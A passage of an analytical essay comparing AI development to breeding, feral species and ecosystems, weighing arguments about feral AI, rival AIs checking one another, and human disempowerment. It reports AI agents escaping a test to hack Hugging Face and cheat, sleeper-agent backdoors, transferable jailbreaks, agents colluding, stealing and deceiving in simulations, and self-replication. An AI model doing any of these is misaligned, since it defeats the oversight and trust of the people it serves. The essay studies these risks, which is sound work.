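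Boudry replies that farming had no central authority either. Thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes and produced different kinds of dogs. Many breeders with different aims should therefore make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish. A criminal who selects AI for hacking is also a breeder, and the harm comes from the criminal's aims.

Boudry is right about the definition, and it matters because blind selection favours anything that spreads, whereas a criminal usually wants a tool that obeys him. But his argument assumes that people get roughly what they select for. Researchers could test this by tracking which modified models people copy most and how those models behave. If models from unrelated groups kept developing the same harmful trait that none of the groups wanted, this would weaken the comparison with dog breeds.

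### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers have selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps them escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help them escape. People can control livestock partly because people are smarter, and Müller and colleagues argue that selecting AI systems for ability closes this gap in intelligence.

Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a closer comparison, since they used their hacking skill to get out of a closed test. They did so mostly to cheat on that test. The incident shows that an ordinary assigned task can be enough to lead agents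 to break out, but it is no evidence that these agents had evolved a drive to reproduce.

A better test would compare models of different ability that had received the same obedience training. If the more capable models got around their restrictions more often, Müller and colleagues would be right that selection for ability weakens control. If they didn't, developers could keep selecting for both ability and obedience.

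### Judging by behaviour

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong because developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and rare failures may not show up in tests. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses, a developer who runs 10,000 realistic tests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people use the model 100 million times, it will cause about 1,000 disasters.

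In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the July reply, Boudry agrees that this is a risk but says that breeders always worked this way, judging dogs by looks and behaviour for thousands of years while knowing nothing about genes. He and Friederich had already mentioned that new potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous. However, a breeder could discover a bad potato on one farm, whereas a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy.

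Dogs don't know what a breeder is looking for, but Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that an AI system might understand how people were selecting it and hide its motives. They object that the system would already need selfish motives to do this, so hiding them can't explain where they came from. That is a fair objection to a Darwinian explanation of selfishness, but a system that got selfish motives from some other source might still hide them.

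In the April paper, Müller and colleagues wrote that AI systems already show skill at deception. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories like those people write. A moth doesn't intend to mislead predators either, but genes for misleading wing patterns leave more copies when predators are fooled. Boudry thinks a deployed language model is different because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

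This is hard to reconcile with another of his arguments, that deception lowers a model's fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it. If retraining removes only the deception that testers recognise, the next version may inherit the rest. Selection would then favour evasion in a breeder scenario, where developers fully control reproduction.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers put it there deliberately, so the experiment shows that deception can persist but not that it arises by itself. To show a Darwinian process, someone would have to find that deceptive variants left more descendants than honest ones over several generations.

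### Is the Darwin Gödel Machine a breeder?

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one and has a language model write a modified version. It tests the new agent, and agents that do well are more likely to be picked for further modification. Because the agents write code, an improvement can make them better at producing more improvements. Müller and colleagues think such methods move closer to an ecosystem scenario.

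Boudry points out that humans chose the two tests, one made up of bugs in real software and the other of programming exercises. An agent's results on them largely determine whether it leaves descendants, and no agent copies itself outside the experiment. Judged by who controls reproduction, this is breeding, and anyone can confirm that by reading how the program selects parents.

People can set the selection criterion and still not get what they want. For example, the EURISKO rule that gained undeserved credit for other rules' success won by a standard that a human had set. Selection in the Darwin Gödel Machine would no longer resemble livestock breeding if its agents could gain computing time or copy themselves without passing the tests.

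### How near is the ecosystem scenario?

According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper said that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that AI systems still needed people to maintain them. By July, Müller and colleagues were more alarmed. They cited the two self-replication experiments described earlier as evidence that AI systems could copy themselves without authorisation or explicit prompting. In the later experiment, though, Air and colleagues had told the agents to copy themselves.

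Müller and colleagues accept that these abilities did not evolve and say only that the abilities make a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Copying alone isn't enough, because selection cannot act if every copy is identical.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking a whole system of agents for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances by itself.
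- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has some way of producing variation, such as rewriting its own instructions.
- Something selects among the variants, whether test scores, market success or avoiding detection.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computers.

OpenAI's escaped agents clearly had the last property, and they left messages that influenced other agents. But OpenAI had started every run that the escaped agents recruited, so the agents were not producing their own successors. A population would be clear evidence of an ecosystem scenario if it kept itself going for several generations without human help while inherited changes that increased copying became more common, but nobody has reported such a population.

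Boudry thinks feral AI will plausibly appear at some point, through an accident or a malicious release, but he expects defenders and well-behaved AI systems to contain it. The two sides therefore disagree more about how soon feral AI will appear and how much damage it will do than about whether it can appear.

They also disagree about how to act in the meantime, and no experiment can settle that. Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, because these include the collapse of society. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm. For example, he blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

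### Inheritance and shared history

The constraint argument relies on the species of a mature ecosystem, and neither livestock nor feral animals are much like them. Species in such an ecosystem have had many generations to adapt to one another, mostly through small changes. As Australia's rabbits and the myxoma virus evolved, for example, each had to adapt to only slight changes in the other.

An AI system can change much more from one version to the next than a species can from one generation to the next. A developer can add a skill that no earlier version had, and an update can deliver it to every user within days. A familiar model may then be like a newly arrived species, because people and other systems have no experience of what it can now do. People can't evolve nearly that fast, so they have to rely on laws, habits and technical defences, which also take time to develop.

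Software updates can spread both faults and defences quickly, as the CrowdStrike failure showed, so fast change will sometimes help the defender. But old forests are not evidence of whether attackers or defenders will usually be faster, because neither trees nor their natural enemies can acquire a finished adaptation the way a computer installs an update.

Escaped AI systems would start out domesticated. Feral dogs still resemble pets more than wolves do because they inherit traits that people bred into their ancestors, and escaped AI systems might likewise stay obedient for a while. But selection in dogs works through small inherited differences over many generations, while an AI system that could edit its own instructions or weights might lose its obedience in a single generation.

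## Could rival AI systems hold one another in check?

If feral AI systems could lose their obedience in a single generation, people would need another way to contain them, and one candidate is other AI systems. The science-fiction writer David Brin has made this case for years. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) calls competition "really the only method that ever tamed human predators". Brin (2025) argued in *AI and consciousness* that kings ruled badly because they silenced their critics, and that free speech, courts and science work better because they let people expose one another's mistakes. His favourite comparison is with lawyers, since most people can't outwit a clever lawyer but can hire another one.

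Rival AI systems would not hold one another in check automatically. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) wanted powerful AI systems to be separate individuals, since the parts of a single system have no reason to compete. He proposed that they earn memory or processor time by exposing one another's faults. Those that grew and behaved well could reproduce by splitting into smaller systems, which would keep the competition fair. He expects some to cheat, and accepts that competition needs rules and referees. In *Reason* (2024), he added that AI rivals might catch faults that people can't, and that people could refuse to do business with an AI system that had no ID. According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he also wanted every agent to have a digital licence, and "white hat" AI to fight harmful AI.

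Boudry reaches a similar view by reasoning from evolution. He expects well-behaved AI systems to hunt down feral ones in an arms race like the one over malware, with neither side winning for good. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved so fast that it won before anyone could respond. He finds such a quick victory implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey.

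Rare cases such as the chytrid fungus matter here. Boudry himself mentions another, humans, who helped exterminate many large mammals. He replies that this was a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and "several large and dumb animals", whereas feral AI would have to compete with benign AI. That is a reasonable answer, but it changes the argument, because people's safety would then depend on capable defenders and have little to do with the general tendency of predators to spare some of their prey.

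The comparison with predators is too pessimistic in one respect. Defensive AI systems would get their electricity from their owners, not from the feral systems they hunted, so they could keep hunting even when few feral systems were left. The snakes on Guam likewise kept hunting birds after birds became scarce.

For all this to work, the defenders would have to be about as strong as the feral systems they oppose and have different weaknesses. They would also have to respond as fast as those systems multiply, and gain more from opposing them than from joining them.

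### How close in strength must rivals be?

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much a numerical advantage is worth in battle. Suppose 1,000 fighters meet 800 of equal skill. If they fight a series of duels, the larger side wins with about 200 left. But if everyone can attack any opponent, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are attacking it:

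dA/dt = −cB

dB/dt = −cA

Here A and B are the sizes of the two sides, and c is how quickly each fighter eliminates opponents. These equations keep A² − B² constant, so the larger side ends with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 fighters. In 1993, Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge applied the same reasoning to battles between ants. Agents that can all reach the same target over a network seem closer to the second case. If so, a side with a 25% lead could eliminate its rival and keep most of its own strength, though nobody has tested whether contests between AI systems follow this rule.

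Defenders would probably start with more hardware, because their owners can buy data centres while feral systems would have to steal computing time. But a feral system might be more capable than any model available to the defenders. *Could a company overpower nations?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the related problem of keeping AI companies at similar levels. It points out that this is hard to do precisely, and that a closer race leaves companies less room to make their systems safe. One alternative it suggests is making companies sell any model they use internally. Defenders could then buy the best models, but so could criminals.

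### Do different models make different mistakes?

Brin's argument assumes that rivals have different blind spots. He writes that everyone is deluded to some degree, but that people seldom share the same delusions and so can often see each other's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this holds for language models. It compared the answers that pairs of models gave to multiple-choice questions both had got wrong. In Stanford University data on 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In Hugging Face data on 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

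Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared mistakes. In the Stanford data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers over 13 points more often. So the more accurate models, which would seem the best defenders, also tended to make the most similar mistakes.

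Shared errors can greatly weaken a check. Suppose one model gets 10 per cent of questions wrong and a second model of equal accuracy checks its answers. If their errors are independent and each question has three wrong options, both models give the same wrong answer about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the second model instead misses half of the questions the first one misses, and gives the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, errors get past the check on 3 per cent of all questions, nine times as often.

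*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found even more agreement between models. Among the models that missed a question, 87 per cent on average chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so on about one question in seven the vote missed a right answer that at least one model had given.

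This is a bigger problem for voting than for Brin's proposal, in which rival AIs would argue rather than vote. A single dissenter might be enough if a referee could recognise that it was right, but AI referees may have trouble doing this. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct when it had made the same errors, and it underrated more accurate models.

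These studies probably overstate the problem somewhat. Students who had never met would also tend to choose the same tempting wrong answer, so comparing models with random guessing sets a low bar. Some of the agreement also comes from errors in the tests, which partly explain why *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one on which they all gave the same answer.

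Exam questions also measure only indirectly whether one trick would fool or disable many systems. Andy Zou and colleagues tested this more directly in 2023. They searched for strings of text that made freely available models ignore their safety training, then tried the strings on commercial models. The attack worked on Google's PaLM 2 about 66 per cent of the time and on Anthropic's Claude 2 about 2 per cent. Those models are old now, but the result suggests that weaknesses can carry over from one company's models to another's, but don't always. A mixed group of defenders would be safer than a monoculture, but less safe than the number of suppliers suggests.

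### Can defenders keep up?

Birds eat many spruce budworm caterpillars when the insect is scarce, but each bird can eat only so many in a day. Once the caterpillars multiply beyond that limit, the birds hardly slow the outbreak. Defensive AI could have the same limit. Suppose 10 feral systems double in number every day and defenders can remove 1,000 a day. If the defenders start after six days, they face 640 systems and eliminate them within two more days. If they start after seven days, they face 1,280 systems, which multiply faster than the defenders can remove them.

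Defenders might also copy themselves, increasing their capacity much faster than birds can. But they would need permission to enter the machines where feral systems were running, and they would need to know that something was wrong. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes an incident that nobody outside the company responsible had known about. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote a report on it, said that the company should have disclosed it immediately. The rewards Brin suggests for exposing a rival's faults would give outsiders a reason to look for such incidents, but most of the evidence would still be on the company's own computers.

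### When would rivals become allies?

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Miscoordination means systems with the same goal fail to cooperate. Conflict means systems with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion means systems cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. Brin's plan has to avoid all three, so its defenders must work together, limit the damage from their fights, and refuse to side with the systems they are watching. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a specific danger for safety schemes that set AI systems against one another.

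Having more rivals can make collusion harder. Suppose a group of AI systems could steal something worth 200 units and share it equally. Each member has a 10 per cent chance of informing on the others, and if anyone does, nobody gets anything from the theft. Anyone who reports the plan at the start earns 10 units. With two members, the expected share is 81 units, so stealing is better than reporting. With ten, it is only about 7, so reporting is better. But this assumes that the members decide independently. If they are ten copies of one model that either all inform or all stay silent, the expected share is 18 units, and stealing is again the better choice.

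In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) thinks AI systems will easily understand the idea of dividing into separate units, but may find it hard to keep those units separate enough to "truly and sincerely compete".

Collusion doesn't require a secret agreement. Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs too, then gradually returned to high prices. The programs held one another in check at their customers' expense. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes similar tacit collusion among the dangers of using AI agents to trade electricity, though it relies on an imagined scenario rather than an experiment.

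### Experiments with groups of agents

A 2024 experiment by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues also tested whether language models sharing a resource would restrain themselves or one another. Five agents fished in a simulated lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. The fish they left each month doubled, up to that limit, so each agent could have taken 10 tonnes a month forever, but most models of the time emptied the lake.

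The blogger snats ran a rougher experiment in September 2026, described in *The agents, they just want to talk*. Five copies of GPT-5.6 had to stay alive as long as possible. Each received a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model produces, and could take more from a common pool that refilled from time to time. In one run, they raced to empty the pool but later began to leave notes for one another and cooperate. In another, where they had to sign every message in a shared file, they worked out that they could steal from one another and openly planned joint thefts. One agent took 1,750 tokens from another that had started with 2,000.

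The agents readily formed alliances against a third party, which could defeat Brin's plan. But snats had told them to survive, and gave them less to start with in the run with the thefts, so it is impossible to tell whether signed messages, the smaller starting resources or chance made the difference.

The most detailed experiment is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), in which the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents could talk, trade, propose rules and vote on them. They could also steal, punch one another and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade it. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it.

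| Model running the agents | Survivors out of ten | Violence | Confirmed deceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | Medium | 12 |

The Claude town was the most peaceful, but its agents were a weak check on one another. They voted for proposals 98 per cent of the time. The deceptions were mostly agents begging for credits while hiding the ones they had. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules, but they all died. This looks like miscoordination, since they all needed energy and never organised to get it.

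The best evidence for restraint comes from the mixed town, where Grok agents lived with other models and broke rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 4.6 per cent when they lived only with each other. Akkil and colleagues think that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. The Gemini agents changed much less, with their rate falling from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent. Two of them committed 216 of the town's 237 offences, while a third Gemini agent committed three. New offences levelled off over time, which Akkil and colleagues take as a possible sign of restraint, but the deaths of seven of the ten agents could also explain it.

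Agents often offered corrupt deals but rarely completed them. In the Grok town alone, they made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades across all five towns, and no paid bribes. This gives some hope that alliances between AI systems would be hard to arrange. However, the agents ran on cheap models, and the detailed figures come from one run per town. More capable agents cooperated without such trouble when they attacked Hugging Face.

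### Releasing an enemy on purpose

Biological control, in which people deliberately release a pest's natural enemy to suppress it, is a closer counterpart to "white hat" AI than a wild predator is. One of its first major successes was in California, where cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, was ruining citrus orchards in the 1880s. The US government sent an entomologist, Albert Koebele, to Australia to look for the insect's natural enemies. The first 129 vedalia beetles, a kind of ladybird, arrived in the winter of 1888–89, and within about a year the scale was no longer a serious problem.

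The beetle suited the job because it eats almost nothing but cottony cushion scale and its relatives, and breeds faster than they do. It has never eradicated the scale, and both insects still live in California in small numbers. In the 1940s, growers who sprayed DDT against other pests killed the beetles, and the scale came back.

The cane toad was a different choice. In 1935, scientists brought about 100 toads from Hawaii to Queensland, bred them and released the young to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The beetles' grubs feed underground and the adults mostly stay out of a toad's reach, so the toads ate other things and spread across northern Australia. The toads are poisonous, and native predators that had never encountered them died after biting them. At some sites, numbers of large monitor lizards fell by around 90 per cent.

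A specialist like the vedalia beetle can do little harm if it fails to control its target, while a generalist like the cane toad can become a pest itself. Defensive AI systems would likewise be safer with narrow abilities and permissions. But a narrow defender might be too weak against a feral system with broader abilities, so people may have to choose between a defender that is safe to release and one that is strong enough to help.

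Most releases of natural enemies fail to bring the pest under satisfactory control. In 2016, Matthew Cock and colleagues published a count of 6,158 introductions of insects against insect pests up to 2010. About a third established a population, and only a tenth controlled the pest satisfactorily. The success rate per pest was higher, because people often tried several enemies against the same one. Of 588 pests, 172, or 29 per cent, were satisfactorily controlled. These figures may be somewhat low, because nobody recorded the results of some releases.

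### A balance that protects bystanders

More than two thirds of the enemies that established themselves in Cock and colleagues' count did not bring satisfactory control. An enemy can settle down alongside a pest without saving the crop, and a simple equation shows why. If N is the number of pests per tree and P the number of enemies, then

dP/dt = P(gN − m)

Here m is the enemies' death rate, and g measures how well they turn pests into offspring. The enemies' numbers hold steady only when N equals m/g. If m is 0.2 a week and g is 0.01, the balance is at 20 pests per tree. This number doesn't depend on how many pests a tree can tolerate. If the crop fails at 10 per tree, the grower loses it even though pest and enemy are in balance. An enemy three times as efficient would lower the balance to about 7 and save the crop.

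AI systems could keep one another in check and still harm people, as the pricing programs harmed their customers. Two rival systems might each stop the other from taking over the electricity supply while together using most of it. They could also do serious damage by fighting, even if neither won.

The Foresight Institute, an American organisation concerned with future technologies, has published a version of the rivalry argument that it traces to *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In this version, people "peer upward" and are reassured to see many great minds compete politely under civil rules. These people are spectators, and the rules protect them only if somebody can enforce them. Brin's proposal would enforce rules by rewarding AI systems with memory and processor time, which works only while the systems cannot get these resources some other way.

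## Could humans keep a secure place beside more capable AI systems?

The fourth premise of the constraint argument is that whatever limits AI systems would leave the host environment intact. Some people defend this premise by pointing out that very unequal species often live side by side.

### Do most species leave one another alone?

Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* that a powerful AI system with its own goals would probably not destroy or subjugate humanity. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He sorts most relations between species into mutualism, avoidance and indifference. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. They could try to exterminate jellyfish, but swimming away is easier. They pay no attention to plankton. He imagines clever bees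 12,000 years ago worrying about the rise of humans, and thinks they would have been right to see a danger but would have overestimated it.

This is hard to dispute as a count of relations between species, but most pairs are harmless to each other only because they never meet, like a cactus in Mexico and a cod in the North Sea. A species can also be safe from nearly all others and still be wiped out by one. If each of 1,000 species independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out a given species, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent.

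The answer also depends on the cases chosen for comparison, so base rates can support almost any estimate. Few alien species do documented harm, but North America lost most of its large mammals after humans arrived, though climate may have contributed. A newcomer that is more capable than the residents and spreads everywhere they live resembles those humans more than it resembles the average alien species.

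Brennan-Marquez concedes that indifference can be destructive. People had nothing against the rainforest species they harmed by clearing land, and an AI system with the goal of making the earth a perfect sphere might doom civilisation without any hostility. He replies that greater ability makes every option easier. A technology that could kill all jellyfish could also protect each diver from the nearest one, so he sees no reason to expect disasters to become a larger share of outcomes.

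That is a fair point about conflicts in which the stronger side has to decide what to do about the weaker, but it doesn't cover side effects. People building a road through a wood don't decide what to do about the beetles there. Side effects tend to grow with the scale of the stronger side's activities, and a more capable system can act on a larger scale.

He also expects greater ability to make cooperation easier. The AI researcher Katja Grace has asked why people don't trade with ants. He thinks the main obstacle is that people and ants can't communicate, which would not be a problem between people and AI. But someone who could talk to ants would still hire them only if they did the work more cheaply than a small robot.

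### Entering the human niche

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that invasive species are a better comparison than predators and prey. They point out that predators and prey live in different ways, and that a predator needs its prey. AI companies, by contrast, design their systems to do what people do. When an invader with large advantages enters a native species' niche, the native species usually ends up with a smaller role, if it survives.

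AI systems could do the same work as people without needing all the same resources, since they don't need food. But most adults pay for food and housing by working. If AI systems take over that work, the income goes to their owners, or to the systems themselves if the law lets them hold money. Whoever receives it can then buy land and energy that people also need. Households and data centres already draw on the same power grids.

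The competition equations from the discussion of mature ecosystems can show how much overlap a weaker species can survive, if each species has its own carrying capacity. In this example, the resident (species 1) has a capacity K₁ of 100, and the newcomer (species 2) has a capacity K₂ of 200. The newcomer's effect on the resident, a, is 0.4, and the resident's effect on the newcomer, b, is 0.3. The populations N₁ and N₂ are steady when N₁ + 0.4N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.3N₁ = 200, which gives about 23 residents and 193 newcomers. The table shows what happens when only the newcomer's capacity changes.

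| Newcomer's capacity | Residents | Newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 68 | 80 |
| 200 | 23 | 193 |
| 240 | 5 | 239 |
| 300 | 0 | 300 |

In the last row, the newcomer stops growing at 300, but by then the resident is gone. A limit on AI systems would protect people only if the limit were low enough or the overlap between AI systems and people were small enough.

The resident disappears once aK₂ exceeds K₁, which here happens at a newcomer capacity of 250. The largest overlap the resident can survive therefore shrinks as the newcomer's capacity grows, from 0.5 at a capacity of 200 to 0.1 at 1,000 and 0.01 at 10,000. If new data centres keep raising the capacity for AI, an overlap that the resident could survive at first can later eliminate it without increasing.

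The equations also suggest testing whether a species' place is secure by checking if it would recover after becoming rare. With the newcomer settled at 200, a nearly extinct resident population would grow again at a fifth of its maximum rate, but with the newcomer at 300 it would keep shrinking just as fast. If the maximum is 1 per cent a year, the population would shrink by 0.2 per cent a year and take about 350 years to halve, which is slow enough that people living through the decline could easily mistake it for coexistence.

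We can't learn from any of this how much people and AI systems will overlap, or whether the effect will be harmful. If each newcomer in the example helped the resident as much as it now harms it, so that a was −0.4, the resident would rise to about 161 and the newcomer would settle at about 152.

### Plankton and separate niches

Competing species sometimes coexist when theory seems to predict that they can't. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson described the "paradox of the plankton". A lake can hold dozens of species of floating algae that all need light and the same few nutrients, in water that seems much the same throughout. Competitive exclusion should leave only a few of them. Hutchinson's main explanation was that conditions change before any species has time to eliminate the others.

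Changing conditions help a species only if some of them favour it. Suppose two algae start in equal numbers. Over the warm months the first doubles relative to the second, and over the cool months the second doubles relative to the first, so after a year they are equal again. If the first alga instead gains 10 per cent on the second even in the cool months, it outnumbers the second by more than 2,600 to one after ten years.

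Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing found another possible explanation in 1999. In their models, competition for three or more nutrients could keep algae numbers fluctuating forever, even in constant conditions, and many species could then coexist on a few resources. This too depends on the species having different strengths.

To persist among several superintelligent systems in a similar way, humans would need recurring conditions in which they did better than the AI systems. There would be few of these if the AI systems were better at nearly everything. Long blackouts are one example, because people cope with a month without electricity better than data centres do, but few people would want their future to depend on them.

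Separate niches are a more promising option. AI systems could use deserts or orbits that people hardly need, and laws could reserve farmland, water and electricity for people. Nature reserves work this way for other species, but they also show the arrangement's weakness. Elephants can't enforce a park's boundaries, so they depend on people continuing to respect them.

### Would machines remake the environment?

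Even AI systems that took nothing from people directly might alter the conditions people live in, much as cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Remmelt Ellen sets out an argument by his mentor, Forrest Landry, that any AI able to maintain itself without people would eventually do this, whatever its goals:

1. The parts of such a system wear out, so it must run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make replacements.
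2. The parts vary, and some happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts like them. Those become more common, even if nobody planned it.
3. Artificial parts need different conditions from living bodies. Making chips takes temperatures above 1,400°C, for example, while computing works best in the cold.
4. No control system can detect and correct more than a fraction of these effects. Correction also removes only the harmful variants it can detect, leaving the others to spread.
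5. Over time the environment therefore moves towards what machines need and out of the range in which people can live.

Landry estimates that this would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years.

The temperature example is not very convincing, because people can work a few metres from a furnace at 1,400°C. Waste heat is a better example. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the earth's surface, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre. A hundred times as much would be about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At 3 per cent growth a year, energy use would reach that level in about 155 years. Solar power would add much less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the earth anyway.

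A commenter on Ellen's post replied that intelligent planning already works much faster than selection, so an AI system that cared about people could anticipate the problem. It could compare copies of its software and switch off any that had changed, or put most of its machinery on uninhabited planets. If nothing else worked, it could shut itself down. Ellen answered that correcting a flipped bit is much simpler than correcting the combined effects of a world's factories.

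Both arguments have some merit. Software checks can remove much of the variation that selection needs, but they can't detect whether a factory is slowly poisoning a river. People can find that out by measuring the water. Ellen and Landry give reasons to expect a pressure towards machine-friendly conditions, but don't show that it must overcome every attempt to resist it. The reply assumes that an AI system would try to resist this pressure. Even if intelligence can stabilise the environment, the result depends on which environment the system tries to maintain.

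### What keeps partners honest

Brennan-Marquez's most hopeful category is mutualism, and biologists know a good deal about what makes it last. A partner that takes the benefit without contributing its share would normally do better than one that contributes, so something has to penalize cheating.

Soybeans penalize root bacteria that fail to supply them with nitrogen. These bacteria normally turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and receive sugars in return. In a study reported in 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues stopped some bacteria from doing this by replacing the nitrogen around them with argon. Those bacteria reproduced only about half as well as those with nitrogen, probably because the plant had reduced their oxygen supply.

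Reef fish also use partner choice. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefer to eat the clients' protective mucus. A client that can reach several cleaners tends to go to a different one after being bitten. A client with only one cleaner nearby can't switch and is more likely to chase the cleaner.

In other mutualisms, each partner depends on the other. Aphids live on plant sap that lacks certain nutrients, and bacteria inside their cells make the missing ones. The bacteria pass from mother to offspring and can't live outside aphids, so they do well only if the aphids do. The partnership has lasted well over 100 million years.

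Mutualisms break down when a partner finds a substitute or no longer needs the service. Dylan Weese and colleagues studied fields in Michigan where researchers had added nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years. With nitrogen in the soil, clover depended less on its bacteria, and the bacteria evolved to be less beneficial to the plants. Clover grown with bacteria from the fertilised plots weighed 17 to 30 per cent less than clover grown with bacteria from unfertilised plots.

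Todd Palmer and colleagues found another such case in Kenya, where acacia trees feed and house ants that drive away browsing animals. Where fences kept out elephants and giraffes, the trees no longer needed the ants' defense against browsing, and after ten years they were producing less nectar and fewer of the swollen thorns in which the ants live. A species that defends trees poorly partly replaced the protective ants, and the trees grew more slowly and died more often.

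People can use the same methods on AI systems by switching suppliers or cutting off computing power. For now, AI systems also need people to build chips and repair power stations. These checks get weaker if AI systems learn to do without people. Bengio and colleagues expect that a self-preserving AI system might keep a mutually beneficial deal only until it could take over. They argue that deals between people tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict.

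Samuel Butler's comparison with horses is less comforting now than it was in 1863. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when farms and cities depended on them. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them, it had about 3 million. The number fell even though people had not turned against horses. Most of the remaining horses were kept for pleasure, and their numbers depended on how many people wanted one.

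### Losing influence without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that something similar could happen to people even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, pay for labour had been around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending was about 70 per cent. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and that reason would weaken if it depended on taxes from AI companies instead.

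In terms of mutualism, a strike is a sanction, and it works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks, expect competition to push firms and governments to replace people with AI. Companies that profit from this can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to defend their position through politics.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 90 of them. Later it produces 1,000 and people receive 100. People are slightly richer, but their share has fallen from 90 to 10 per cent. If prices stay the same, this is only relative disempowerment. But suppose people used to spend 18 units on food and energy, and AI companies bidding for land and electricity push those prices up tenfold. The same food and energy now cost 180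 units, more than people's whole income, so the disempowerment is absolute. In the competition equations, the newcomer's capacity has grown while the overlap has stayed the same.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Much of their argument does depend on that assumption. People who were losing their jobs and savings might well stop the process while they still had votes, and its slow pace would give them time. Kulveit and colleagues answer that no single group could easily stop it, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but doesn't show that it would fail.

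Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most no longer work, yet in many countries they have secure incomes and considerable political influence, so property and the vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, pensioners live among workers who are related to them and expect to grow old themselves, which gives the workers reasons to maintain these protections. AI systems would not automatically have such reasons.

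### Helping the AI that helps people

Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could favor AI systems that help people. In their model, each AI instance either performs a service for people, which slows its own copying, or spends everything on making copies. Occasionally a failure hits a whole lineage at once, perhaps because of a fault in its shared weights, and people choose which instances to restore. If they mostly restore the helpful ones, helping protects a lineage against these failures, and a lineage that does some helping can outgrow one that does none.

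Suppose that people offer only this help after failures, and no rewards in normal times. The share of helpful instances that selection favours is then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

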